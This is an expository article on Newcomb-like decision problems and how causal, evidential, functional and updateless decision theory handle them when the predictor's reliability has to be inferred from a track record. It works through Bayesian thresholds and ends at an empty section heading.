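# Newcomb-like problems when the predictor's reliability must be learned from evidence

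## What are predictor problems, and what do decision theories say about them?

A predictor problem is a decision problem in which someone has already forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the best-known example, Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have since used it to test theories of rational choice, because theories that agree on whether to buy insurance or carry an umbrella give opposite advice when a good forecaster is involved.

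Most discussions stipulate that the predictor (often called Omega) is always or almost always right and describes the rules truthfully. An agent who met such a predictor outside a thought experiment would have no guarantee of either. She would have a track record to go on, a prior opinion about how common frauds are, and perhaps some doubt about her own position. How this uncertainty affects each theory's standard advice depends on how the theory reaches that advice.

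### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of the agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago the Predictor forecast her choice. If it foresaw one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it foresaw two-boxing, it left the box empty. It has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this. Write M for the large prize and K for the small sure one:

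| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

(The transparent box is a later convenience. In Nozick's original, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note, both boxes are opaque.)

Each choice has a good argument for it, and Nozick presented both in a contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. The dominance argument starts from the fact that the million is either already in the box or not. If it is, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. In either case, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

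The argument from expected value weights each payoff by its probability given the choice. With a perfect Predictor, people who take one box get M ($1,000,000) and people who take both get K ($1,000). One-boxing still has a much higher expected value if the Predictor is occasionally wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing when the Predictor is right 99% of the time.

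The dominance argument no longer works if the columns of the payoff table are "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice is better in both columns. Many of Gardner's readers took this as a refutation. They wrote that dominance applies only where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the state "the million is in the box" plainly is not.

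Nozick had considered that reply in his original essay and rejected it with an example. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died of a hereditary disease that strikes in one's middle thirties, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. T did not carry the gene. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father, and so that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since a career cannot change who one's father is. He concluded that an act must influence the state, not merely provide evidence about it, to set dominance aside. One-boxers therefore have to explain how the Predictor's forecast differs from the man's paternity. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.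 The rest proposed to cheat or thought that the story could not happen.

### Three relatives

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The Predictor has put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 in the first box upon seeing both boxes full. If she sees that both are full, should she leave the $1,000? She already knows how much money each box contains, so the Predictor's reliability can't tell her anything more about that.

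Parfit's hitchhiker comes from a case in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). A driver whose car has broken down at midnight in a desert promises the only other motorist around a great reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The motorist can see this in his face, and the driver spends the night in the desert. In a later version, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst and the motorist is an expert reader of facial expressions. Yudkowsky and Soares set the price of the ride at $1,000, from a cash machine in town, and the loss from dying at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The motorist stops only for people who she foresees will pay, and she cannot make them pay. The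 question is whether the traveller should pay once he is safe. With these numbers the problem has the structure of transparent Newcomb, because the agent gets M only if the Predictor foresees that she will give up K when she already has M.

In the problem described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), the Predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet the Predictor again or gain anything by paying. Yet before the toss, an agent disposed to pay could expect ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while one disposed to refuse could expect nothing. Nesov stipulates that the Predictor is absolutely honest. The puzzle depends on this stipulation because the agent never sees any evidence of the $10,000.

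### Four theories of choice

Followers of all four theories below maximise expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability, add up the products and pick the option with the largest total. They differ over which probabilities to use and over what the options are. (In what follows, dollars stand in for utility.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. There are several formulations. In David Lewis's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, the agent spreads her probability over dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. If D₁, D₂ and so on are these hypotheses, the expected utility of an act A is

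EU(A) = Σ P(Dᵢ) × U(Dᵢ and A).

In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If q is the agent's probability that it is full, causal decision theory values one-boxing at qM and two-boxing at qM + K. Two-boxing is worth K more whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, even if the Predictor is perfect. On the causal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, an agent who one-boxes with a perfect Predictor is certain to get M but would still have done better by taking both.

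Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act that would be the best news. Its probabilities are conditional on the act. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world,

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(Sᵢ and A),

where P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is P(S and A) divided by P(A). Given one-boxing, a perfect Predictor has certainly filled the box. Given two-boxing, it has certainly left it empty. M is more than K, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces the split between CDT and EDT to a single requirement on decision tables. Everyone agrees that the states in the columns should be independent of the acts in the rows. For CDT the independence has to be causal, and for EDT it has to be probabilistic. Hence the quarrel over Nozick's two tables. The columns about what the Predictor foresaw pass the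 causal test and fail the probabilistic one. If the Predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, the columns "right" and "wrong" do the reverse: they pass the probabilistic test, but with the contents of the box already settled, the agent's act decides whether the forecast comes out right.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside the Predictor. They compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both show 7336. An agent and a Predictor's accurate model of her are related in the same way. When she imagines two-boxing, she must also imagine the model two-boxing and the box empty, so she takes one box. FDT differs from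 EDT in Nozick's paternity case, where nobody has modelled the man's reasoning and the correlation is only statistical, so FDT lets him go to graduate school. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the theory has a gap. Reasoning about a fixed procedure giving a different output means reasoning about something logically impossible, and they describe working out from evidence what depends on the procedure as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

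An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looks best from its prior, without updating on any observations. Wei Dai described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's puzzle according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, though the name came later. He asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives a string of memories and sensory data, and must output a string.

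### Acts and policies

An act is something an agent does in her current situation, and a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) counts policy selection as one of two recent insights in the field. The transparent Newcomb problem shows what changes when an agent selects policies instead of acts.

The agent in that problem may see a full box or an empty one, and in each case she can take both boxes or leave the $1,000, so she has four possible policies. Under two of them, she leaves the $1,000 if the box is full. A perfect Predictor fills the box for an agent with either of these policies, and she collects M. Under the other two, she takes both boxes if the box is full, so the Predictor leaves it empty and she gets K or nothing. The best policy therefore includes leaving the $1,000 when the box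 is full. But if she chooses an act after seeing the million, she compares M + K with M and takes both boxes. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, but in the first she chooses a rule for everything she might see, while in the second she chooses an act given what she sees.

This explains why EDT agrees with FDT and UDT in the original problem but not in the other three. In the original, the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and her choice is still evidence about what is in the box. Once she has looked inside, reached town, or learned that the coin fell tails, her choice can no longer give her good news. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that in counterfactual mugging, followers of CDT and EDT refuse the Predictor's request when it comes, though before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing.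 FDT reaches UDT's answers slightly differently. Its follower does not update her probabilities on what she sees, but uses it only to determine which output of her decision procedure she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through counterfactual mugging in these terms, but the rule implies that she should pay, because the Predictor also consults her output for "asked on tails" when the coin lands heads.

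If the Predictor is perfect and honest, and the agent knows it, the verdicts are these:

| Problem, and what the agent knows when she chooses | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: contents of the opaque box unknown | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb: both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker: safe in town | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
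| Counterfactual mugging: coin fell tails | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

Two of the table's entries under EDT are the usual ones, but they assume that the Predictor has some chance of error, however small. If the Predictor cannot err, "the box is full and she takes both" and "he is in town and refuses" both have probability zero. A probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares have their evidential agent ignore any act with probability zero. Taken literally, this rule would leave one-boxing and paying as the only acts to consider, so changing the Predictor from almost perfect to perfect can by itself reverse EDT's verdict.

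The table does not settle who is right, because both sides agree on which agents end up with more money. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but he maintains that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists can add that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had, without needing to bind oneself. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by comparing the options available at the time or by how people who choose that way fare. Both sides take the Predictor's abilities for granted.

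### Learning about a forecaster

An agent who cannot take them for granted has to infer them, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability above. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

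Suppose a forecaster of yes-or-no events is either an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Experts are rare, so the prior for "expert" is 0.2. She then gets three forecasts right in a row. The likelihood of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for an expert and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for a guesser. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.1458 and 0.1, so the posterior for "expert" is 0.1458 / 0.2458, or about 0.59. There is still a chance of about 41% that she is a guesser who got lucky. The chance that her next forecast is right is 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 74%. If she had missed one of the three, the posterior for "expert" would have been about 0.14, which is below the prior.

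The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of expert to guesser are 1 to 4, and the evidence is about 5.8 times as likely from an expert as from a guesser (0.729 / 0.125). Multiplying these gives posterior odds of about 1.46 to 1. Followers of CDT and EDT use the posterior to choose an act, while a follower of UDT uses the prior to choose a policy, which may specify different acts after different records.

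Stipulating a perfect and honest Predictor closes three questions that the agent would otherwise have to answer in some such way:

- How accurate is the Predictor? Yudkowsky and Soares give theirs a record of 99% correct on similar predictions. The agent still has to get from that record to the chance that it is right about her, today, and then ask whether the chance is high enough for the stakes.
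- Is it honest? In their statement of Newcomb's problem the Predictor only *claims* to have filled the box according to its forecast. In counterfactual mugging everything the agent knows about the coin and the $10,000 comes from the party asking for her money.
- Is the agent who she thinks she is? A Predictor might make its forecast by running a simulation of her, and if the simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one, then standing in front of two boxes does not tell her which of the two she is.

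## How accurate must a predictor be?

Suppose the agent already knows exactly how often the Predictor is right. An evidential decision theorist will one-box if the Predictor is right slightly more than half the time, while a causal decision theorist will take both boxes however accurate it is.

### The evidential threshold

Let r1 be the probability that the forecast is right given that she one-boxes, and r2 the probability that it is right given that she two-boxes. If she takes one box, it is full with probability r1. If she takes both, the opaque box is full only if the Predictor got her wrong, which has probability 1 − r2. So

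EU(one box) = r1 × M

EU(both boxes) = (1 − r2) × M + K.

One-boxing has the higher value when r1 × M > (1 − r2) × M + K. Dividing by M and rearranging gives

r1 + r2 > 1 + K/M.

Equivalently, r1 − (1 − r2) must exceed K/M. The left side is how much more likely the box is to be full if she takes one box than if she takes both. If the Predictor is equally reliable about both choices, with accuracy R, the condition becomes R > ½ + K/(2M), or R > 0.5005 at the usual stakes. Many of Gardner's readers calculated this same cutoff.

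| Accuracy R | Evidential value of one box | Evidential value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Some authors use less extreme prizes. The threshold is 0.505 when M is 100 times K, and even when M is only ten times K, any accuracy above 0.55 is enough, as Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) work through a case with prizes of $10 and $1. One-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1 if the Predictor is perfect, but $8 and $3 if it is right 80% of the time. They comment that one-boxing makes less sense when the prediction is imperfect. One-boxing's lead does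 shrink, from $9 to $5, but it remains the better choice at any accuracy above 0.55.

Nozick noted that the readers' cutoff depends on treating each extra dollar as equally valuable. Without that assumption, the cutoff may still be low. For an agent who has savings of $1,000 and values every doubling of her wealth equally, it rises only to about 0.53, even though the sure $1,000 would double her savings. William Riker, a political scientist, had suggested in a letter that one-boxers and two-boxers merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick answered that such people need not differ in how they choose among ordinary gambles. His answer is good because an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes from a Predictor that is right 99% of the time only if $1,000 were worth at least 98% as much to her as $1,000,000.

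### Right about whom?

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between r1 and r2, the Predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but r1 is 0 and r2 is 1, so their sum is less than 1 + K/M. The opaque box is always empty, and an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes. Neal credits this point to Isaac Levi, who argued in 1975 that "highly accurate" leaves the problem indeterminate, because being right about most people does not imply being right about most one-boxers. Neal replies that it is natural to require accuracy for each choice separately, since that measures the Predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way.

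An evidential decision theorist can favor one-boxing even when the Predictor is wrong about most one-boxers. If the Predictor is right about 30% of one-boxers (r1 = 0.3) and 80% of two-boxers (r2 = 0.8), one-boxing has an expected value of $300,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

Agents who choose at random cause a related difficulty. A commenter in the forum thread *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* proposes using a random number generator to take one box with probability 51%. A Predictor that knows this method but cannot foresee the draw does best to predict one-boxing and fill the box, which gives the agent an expected $1,000,490. Nozick closed this loophole by stipulating that the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to base their choice on a random event. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to penalising anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.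 Without the restriction, high accuracy for both choices does not guarantee that an agent's choice gives her evidence about the box. In Neal's example, half of all agents one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A Predictor that can distinguish the two groups is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But an agent who knows which group she belongs to can work out what is in the box before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

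### Why causal decision theory has no threshold

Accuracy does enter a causal decision theorist's calculation, through q, her probability that the opaque box is full. If she thinks she will one-box with probability p, then

q = p × r1 + (1 − p) × (1 − r2).

If a Predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who is 90% sure that she will one-box has q = 0.892, so one-boxing is worth $892,000 and two-boxing $893,000. For an agent who is sure that she will two-box, q = 0.01 and the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Changing r1 or r2 changes both values by the same amount, so two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more.

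The second agent, a causal decision theorist, agrees with an evidential decision theorist that two-boxing is worth $11,000, but they disagree about one-boxing, which she rejects. The evidential decision theorist values it at $990,000, the average one-boxers receive. The second agent values it at $10,000, because her box is probably empty and declining the $1,000 would not fill it.

Appeals to average winnings have not settled the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, whom Neal quotes, argue that one-boxing has the better average return. They assume a Predictor that is right 95% of the time, but Neal observes that the argument seems to work just as well at 51%. William Bamberger, an economist, had already given the two-boxers' answer in a letter to Gardner. He argued that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people, when they should compare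 the payoffs open to one individual.

All this assumes that the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box. A causal decision theorist who doubts this does have a threshold for one-boxing. Suppose she gives probability c to a trick in which the Predictor secretly watches her choose and only then fills the box or leaves it empty. One-boxing gains her M − K if there is a trick and costs her K if there is none, so its expected advantage is cM − K. This is positive when c exceeds K/M, or one in a thousand. A long run of correct forecasts can therefore persuade her to one-box, but only by making some causal influence of this kind more believable.

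### Nozick's guess about 0.6

Nozick wrote in his original essay that it was crucial for the Predictor to be almost certain to be right. He presumed that if its chance of being right were only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". But an evidential decision theorist would one-box at any accuracy above 0.5005, and at 0.6 would value one-boxing at $199,000 more than two-boxing.

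Neal thinks that Nozick was mistaken and that many people would take one box at 0.6. Neither offers survey evidence. Neal does point out that many philosophers accept modest figures, such as the 90% reliable Predictor that J. Dmitri Gallow, Frank Arntzenius and Ahmed all use. In a dissertation quoted in *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, Marion Ledwig wrote that the Predictor need only do slightly better than chance, and that a friend who knows the agent well would be good enough. A commenter there objects that the agent could defeat such a Predictor by asking a second friend for a forecast and doing the opposite. That would make her hard for the first friend to predict, but it does not affect the threshold for other agents.

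Neal has no stake in defending one-boxing, and recommends taking both boxes from any moderately accurate Predictor. The reason for caring about low accuracies is practical. Someone could actually build a Predictor that is right 60% or 70% of the time, and Neal argues that if Newcomb's problem is to teach anything about ordinary decisions, it is best not to assume extreme reliability. (Neal does treat nearly perfect Predictors separately, but only because of how they would have to work.)

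### Is certainty special?

Many people feel that an infallible Predictor poses a different problem from a very good one. Some accounts say that Nozick himself would take one box if the Predictor could not be wrong and both boxes otherwise. The literature on the infallible case includes Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible Predictors* (1988). A more recent forum essay, *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, is an attempt to get one-boxers and two-boxers to agree about this case alone.

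The argument for a difference starts by ruling out two of the four outcomes in the payoff table. If the Predictor is certain to be right, nobody will collect $1,001,000 and nobody will get nothing. Each of the dominance argument's two comparisons involves one of these outcomes, so the agent can no longer make either comparison. She can have $1,000,000 for taking one box or $1,000 for taking both.

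The dominance argument for two-boxing can survive an infallible predictor, depending on what "infallible" means. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, takes an infallible predictor to be one that is "certainly actually correct". An agent can be certain of that without believing that the forecast would have been correct whatever she did. If the box is full and she leaves the $1,000, she misses out on $1,001,000 because of her choice, not because anything prevented her from taking both boxes and proving the Predictor wrong. She would have been $1,000 richer with both, as the dominance argument requires.

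On a stronger reading, the forecast would have matched her choice whichever way she chose. The box would then have been empty if she had taken both, so the dominance argument does fail. But this reading concerns the link between choice and forecast, which does not require a perfect record. A Predictor that watches through a dirty window as she chooses, and then fills the box, will sometimes make a mistake, but the contents of the box still depend on what she does.

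Two-boxers may not need dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle is false, but they still defend two-boxing, using a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. If they are right, ruling out two outcomes would remove one argument for taking both boxes but leave another.

If the Predictor is wrong once in every million forecasts, all four outcomes are possible again. Anyone whose only reason for taking one box was that two of the outcomes were impossible should now take both boxes. Yet the evidential value of each option has changed by only one dollar, to $999,999 for taking one box and $1,001 for taking both.

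A simple model, offered as an illustration, shows how odd this switch would be. Imagine an infallible Predictor that draws a ticket before each forecast. On two tickets in a million, it tosses a coin instead of forecasting. Half of the tosses come out wrong, so its error rate is one in a million. If it tossed a coin, two-boxing is better by $1,000. If it did not, the agent faces an infallible Predictor, and by her own lights one-boxing is better by some amount D. For an agent who weighs gains by their probabilities, switching to two boxes makes sense only if

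0.000002 × $1,000 > 0.999998 × D,

which means that D is less than about a fifth of a cent. Nobody who one-boxes in the hope of a million dollars thinks that the advantage is so small. She could still switch if she followed a rule that puts dominance first wherever it applies and turns to expected value only where it does not. Such a rule would have her give up nearly a million dollars in expected value, as she herself calculates it, over two tickets in a million.

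Ahmed also argues that giving infallibility special treatment is irrational, and that it manifests a well-documented cognitive illusion. Ahmed probably means the certainty effect, since the paper's references include Maurice Allais's 1953 paper on choice under risk and a 1981 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how framing affects decisions. In a standard version of Allais's problem, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each side, so no expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. People seem to give the step from 99% to 100% far more weight than a step of the same size elsewhere. That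 would explain why a perfect Predictor feels so different from one that errs once in a million forecasts, but it would not settle how many boxes to take in either case.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) holds that using the laws of probability to reason about alternative choices makes no sense for someone with perfect knowledge of the system that makes the decision. Someone who knows for certain what she will choose cannot assign probabilities conditional on any other option. An undecided agent facing an infallible Predictor avoids this problem because she still gives both options some probability. Neal sets the infallible Predictor aside for a different reason, doubting that one could exist or that anybody could be absolutely certain of having met one.

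Certainty also differs from any lower accuracy in that nothing else the agent learns about herself can change it. A Predictor that is 90% accurate overall could do no better than a coin toss on a fifth of all agents, and an agent may have reason to think she is one of them. With one error in a million forecasts, that group can include at most two agents in a million. Neal makes a similar point in comparing 90% with 99.99%. But the group's maximum size shrinks steadily as accuracy rises, which gives an agent no reason to change her mind suddenly at 100%.

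In the ticket model, the Predictor in Nozick's guess, with an accuracy of 0.6, is infallible on 20% of its tickets and tosses a coin on the other 80%. Someone who would take one box from an infallible Predictor but both boxes from this one must think that 0.8 × $1,000 is more than 0.2 × D, which means D is under $4,000. For an evidential decision theorist D is $999,000, and for a causal decision theorist it is −$1,000. Even a person who gave evidential values a weight of only 1% and causal values 99% would put D at $9,000 and take one box at 0.6. Nozick's guess holds for causal decision theorists, who take both boxes at any accuracy, but hardly anyone else who weighs gains by their probabilities would agree with it.

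## What does a track record show?

If most people take both boxes, a Predictor can achieve a high hit rate without any skill by predicting two-boxing for everyone. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing seemed so obviously right to him that he expected almost everyone to do it, and he thought a Predictor could be right about 90% of the time this way. Neal quotes this recollection, in which Stalnaker admits that he was "of course factually mistaken" about what people do.

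Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978), and Neal answers it by requiring accuracy for each choice separately. An MIT OpenCourseWare problem set about a similar game does the same, defining "90% reliable" as a 90% chance of a correct forecast given either choice. But an agent who has only a Predictor's overall hit rate can't stipulate its accuracy for each choice.

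A predictor's overall accuracy may not show whether it has any skill. In one of Neal's examples, 15% of people take one box. The Predictor can sort people into a large group, in which 5% one-box, and a smaller group, in which 55% do. If it forecasts the majority choice for each group, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers, or 87% of people overall. Predicting two-boxing for everyone would be correct for 85% of people. Although the two methods differ by only two percentage points in accuracy, an evidential decision theorist values one-boxing at about $626,000 more than two-boxing if the Predictor uses the first method, and at $1,000 less if it uses the second.

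The overall hit rate is more useful if the agent also knows what share of people take one box. If that share is p and the Predictor is wrong about a share e of all players, r1 is at least 1 − e/p, because at worst all the errors fall on one-boxers. Likewise, r2 is at least 1 − e/(1 − p). Johnson (2025), in *Newcomb's Paradox*, cites a *Guardian* poll in which 53.5% of 31,854 voters chose one box. If players divided that way, a Predictor with a 95% hit rate would have to be right about at least 90% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Johnson's slides also cite a 2020 survey of philosophers, in which 31.2% favoured one box and 39.0% favoured both. The forum discussion *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* addresses such differences between groups. The agent would therefore have to know who played, and polls are only a rough guide to how those players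 chose because, as Neal warns, people often answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act.

The best-known versions of the problem give different amounts of detail about the predictor's track record. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being that has often been right about the agent, with no known mistakes, and often right about other people, "many of whom are similar to you". The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes 67 previous experiments without an error, and *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* describes thousands of correct forecasts. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has only 100 observed occasions, but it specifies that the Predictor was right about both one-boxers and two-boxers, which can matter more to an evidential decision theorist than thousands of extra forecasts.

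In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue more broadly that the problem leaves out information, because the two recommendations presuppose different probabilistic relations between the choice and the forecast. Neal answers that one of their readings makes choice and forecast independent, and so discards the Predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. A record that includes both one-boxers and two-boxers is evidence on whether choice and forecast are independent. If they were, both groups would find the million equally often. Two-boxers need not expect equal rates, because they can accept the correlation and still deny that the choice influences what is in the box.

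### From hits and misses to a choice

The following estimate is an illustration. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion about r1, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior), and has a separate uniform prior for r2. She then learns that the Predictor has been right about h1 one-boxers and wrong about m1. For any given value of r1, the likelihood of that record is proportional to

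r1^h1 × (1 − r1)^m1.

Multiplying the prior by this likelihood and rescaling gives a posterior distribution with the mean

E(r1) = (h1 + 1) / (h1 + m1 + 2).

The same formula gives E(r2) from the record on two-boxers. In effect, she adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the real record for each choice.

An evidential decision theorist needs only these two means. Averaging r1 × M over her uncertainty gives E(r1) × M, and the value of two-boxing changes in the same way, so she applies the usual threshold to the means and takes one box if

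E(r1) + E(r2) > 1 + K/M.

How sure she is of the rates makes no difference. Someone certain that r1 is 0.75 and someone who thinks it could equally well be anything from 0.5 to 1 put the same value on one-boxing. (This assumes that her own choice gives her no further evidence about the rates.)

| Record so far | E(r1) | E(r2) | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0.500 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
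| One hit, on a one-boxer | 0.667 | 0.500 | $666,667 | $501,000 |
| One hit, on a two-boxer | 0.500 | 0.667 | $500,000 | $334,333 |
| One miss, on a one-boxer | 0.333 | 0.500 | $333,333 | $501,000 |
| 95 hits on two-boxers, 5 misses on one-boxers | 0.143 | 0.990 | $142,857 | $11,309 |

With no record, she takes both boxes, though she expects that to pay only $1,000 more than taking one. She switches to one box after a single recorded correct prediction, whether the chooser took one box or both.

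The last row is a reason to doubt these priors. It shows the record of a Predictor that always says "two" in a population where 95% of people two-box. She ought to take both boxes in this case, yet she values one-boxing at over $130,000 more than two-boxing. Her estimate of r1 is still above zero after five misses, and she treats the 95 hits on two-boxers as evidence of skill. If the pattern continued, she would go on taking one box until nearly 19,000 people had played. The problem is that r1 and r2 have separate priors. A Predictor that always gives the same answer is always right about one kind of chooser for the same reason that it is always wrong about the other, and separate priors can't represent that connection.

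### Skill, luck and the stopped clock

A more sceptical agent would start with particular kinds of Predictor in mind. Suppose that with probability s the Predictor is skilled, and right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Otherwise, it forecasts by tossing a coin. The two rates then average 0.99s + 0.5(1 − s) each, so their sum is 1 + 0.98s, and an evidential decision theorist takes one box when

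s > K / (0.98 × M).

At the usual stakes, this requires a probability of skill above about 0.00102, or roughly one in 980. If M is only ten times K, the probability must exceed about 0.102.

Each hit multiplies the odds of skill by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Each miss multiplies them by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which cancels nearly six hits. An agent who initially gives skill a one-in-a-million chance will take one box after 11 hits in a row, or after 18 if M is ten times K. She still thinks the Predictor is almost certainly guessing after 11 hits, and probably guessing after 18, but she takes one box because the K she gives up is small compared with M.

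A causal decision theorist who suspects that the Predictor secretly watches her choose needs a similarly short run of correct predictions. A Predictor that watches is always right, so each correct prediction doubles the odds that it is watching rather than guessing. If she starts by giving this a probability of one in a million, ten correct predictions raise it above her threshold of one in a thousand, and she takes one box.

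For the always-"two" Predictor, as for the coin-tosser, r1 + r2 = 1. The same is true of any forecaster whose forecasts are unrelated to the choices. However the agent divides the remaining probability among such forecasters, the threshold for s stays at 0.00102, but the division affects how strongly a given hit supports skill. A hit on a two-boxer is no evidence against the always-"two" Predictor, which would certainly have got it right, but one hit on a one-boxer rules it out. The record in the table's last row is about 26 billion times as likely from an always-"two" Predictor as from a skilled one. An agent who took the always-"two" Predictor at all seriously would take both boxes after seeing that record.

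Her own choice can still matter if she doesn't know which prediction the Predictor always makes. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the Predictor makes one forecast for an entire population. It puts the million in everyone's box if most people would take one box, and in no one's otherwise. Suppose the agent knows that 80% of people make the majority choice but has no idea which choice that is. The Predictor is right about everyone in one group and no one in the other, so its accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers sum to 1. But if she sees herself as a typical member of the population, taking one box is evidence that most people do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her box is full is then 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. An evidential decision theorist values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, so she takes one.

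Neal thinks she should take both boxes. Either everybody's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A track record would end this disagreement. If she saw a single earlier player open the opaque box, she would know what was in her own, and the evidential decision theorist would take both boxes as well.

### What no finite record can establish

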